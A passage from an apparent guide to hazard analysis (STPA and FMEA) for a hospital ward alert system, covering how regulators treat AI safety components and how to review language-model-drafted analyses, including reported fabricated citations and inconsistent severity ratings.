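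The AI Act's requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Under an amendment reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, regulators must take them into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. Aviation authorities keep their own certification procedures. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, to cover what guidelines written for conventional software leave out.

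### When a language model drafted the analysis

A language model can fill in an STPA or FMEA table in minutes, and the result may look better organised than one written by tired analysts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that drafts an STPA, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The paper reports that, without safeguards, a draft may cite a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist, or contain a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Often there is also no record of which model and prompt produced an entry.

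To prevent omissions, their tool creates an empty cell for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. For the ward's seven control actions, that would give 28 cells. The model must fill each cell or justify why it doesn't apply. This is a sensible design, but reviewers can no longer take a full table as a sign that somebody considered every case, because it may only show that the software created the cells.

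Automatic checks then look for vague wording, overconfidence, unverified standards and missing links between entries. If errors remain, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason. Because the checks examine the form of the text, they can flag "staff respond promptly" as vague but would pass a precise time limit twice as long as the one the doctors chose.

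The quality of a draft depends heavily on the model. From their analysis, Tetteh and colleagues derived 21 principles for the content of a draft, such as not inventing facts, and 8 for the surrounding software, such as keeping a log. They then had language models analyse the tool's design and counted how many of these principles came up again:

| Models | Content principles found | Software principles found |
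|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| A weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The count is based on matching words and phrases, so a topic can be counted even if the analysis of it was wrong. Giving the model the 21 specific principles raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 prompts designed to cause trouble, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

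Agreement between models is hard to interpret. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool compare shared words instead, but a comparison by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches for most kinds of entry. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the tool measured agreement. Models trained on similar texts can also agree because they make the same mistake.

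None of the paper's four main findings is based on comparing a draft with an experienced team's analysis or with real accidents. The closest evidence is the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, in which language models were better at listing failures than at rating them. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* similarly reports that, across earlier work, language models sped up the writing and suggested new failures but rated severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. The team should therefore copy severities from the PHA and never let the model generate them.

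Giving the model reliable documents may reduce how much it makes up. *From Documents to Database* (2025) demonstrates an application that drafts FMEAs for industrial equipment from reference documents, and also proposes using existing FMEAs. This approach suits pumps and motors, whose failures are described in many manuals, but no manual describes how nurses on this ward respond to this alert. Mistakes in an existing FMEA can also carry over into the new draft.

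When a model has drafted the analysis, the reviewer should check every cited standard and clause with the body that issued it, and ask ward staff whether each listed control exists. A sentence such as "a second nurse confirms each alert" is easy to believe, and checking its wording will not show whether the control exists. The upward trace needs a larger sample of rows than usual because the model can easily produce plausible entries.

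The hospital can also test the tool before relying on it. It could give the tool a description of an older system, leaving out the incidents on record, and count how many of those incidents the tool's draft covers. The Würzburg team did much the same with an analysis written by people.
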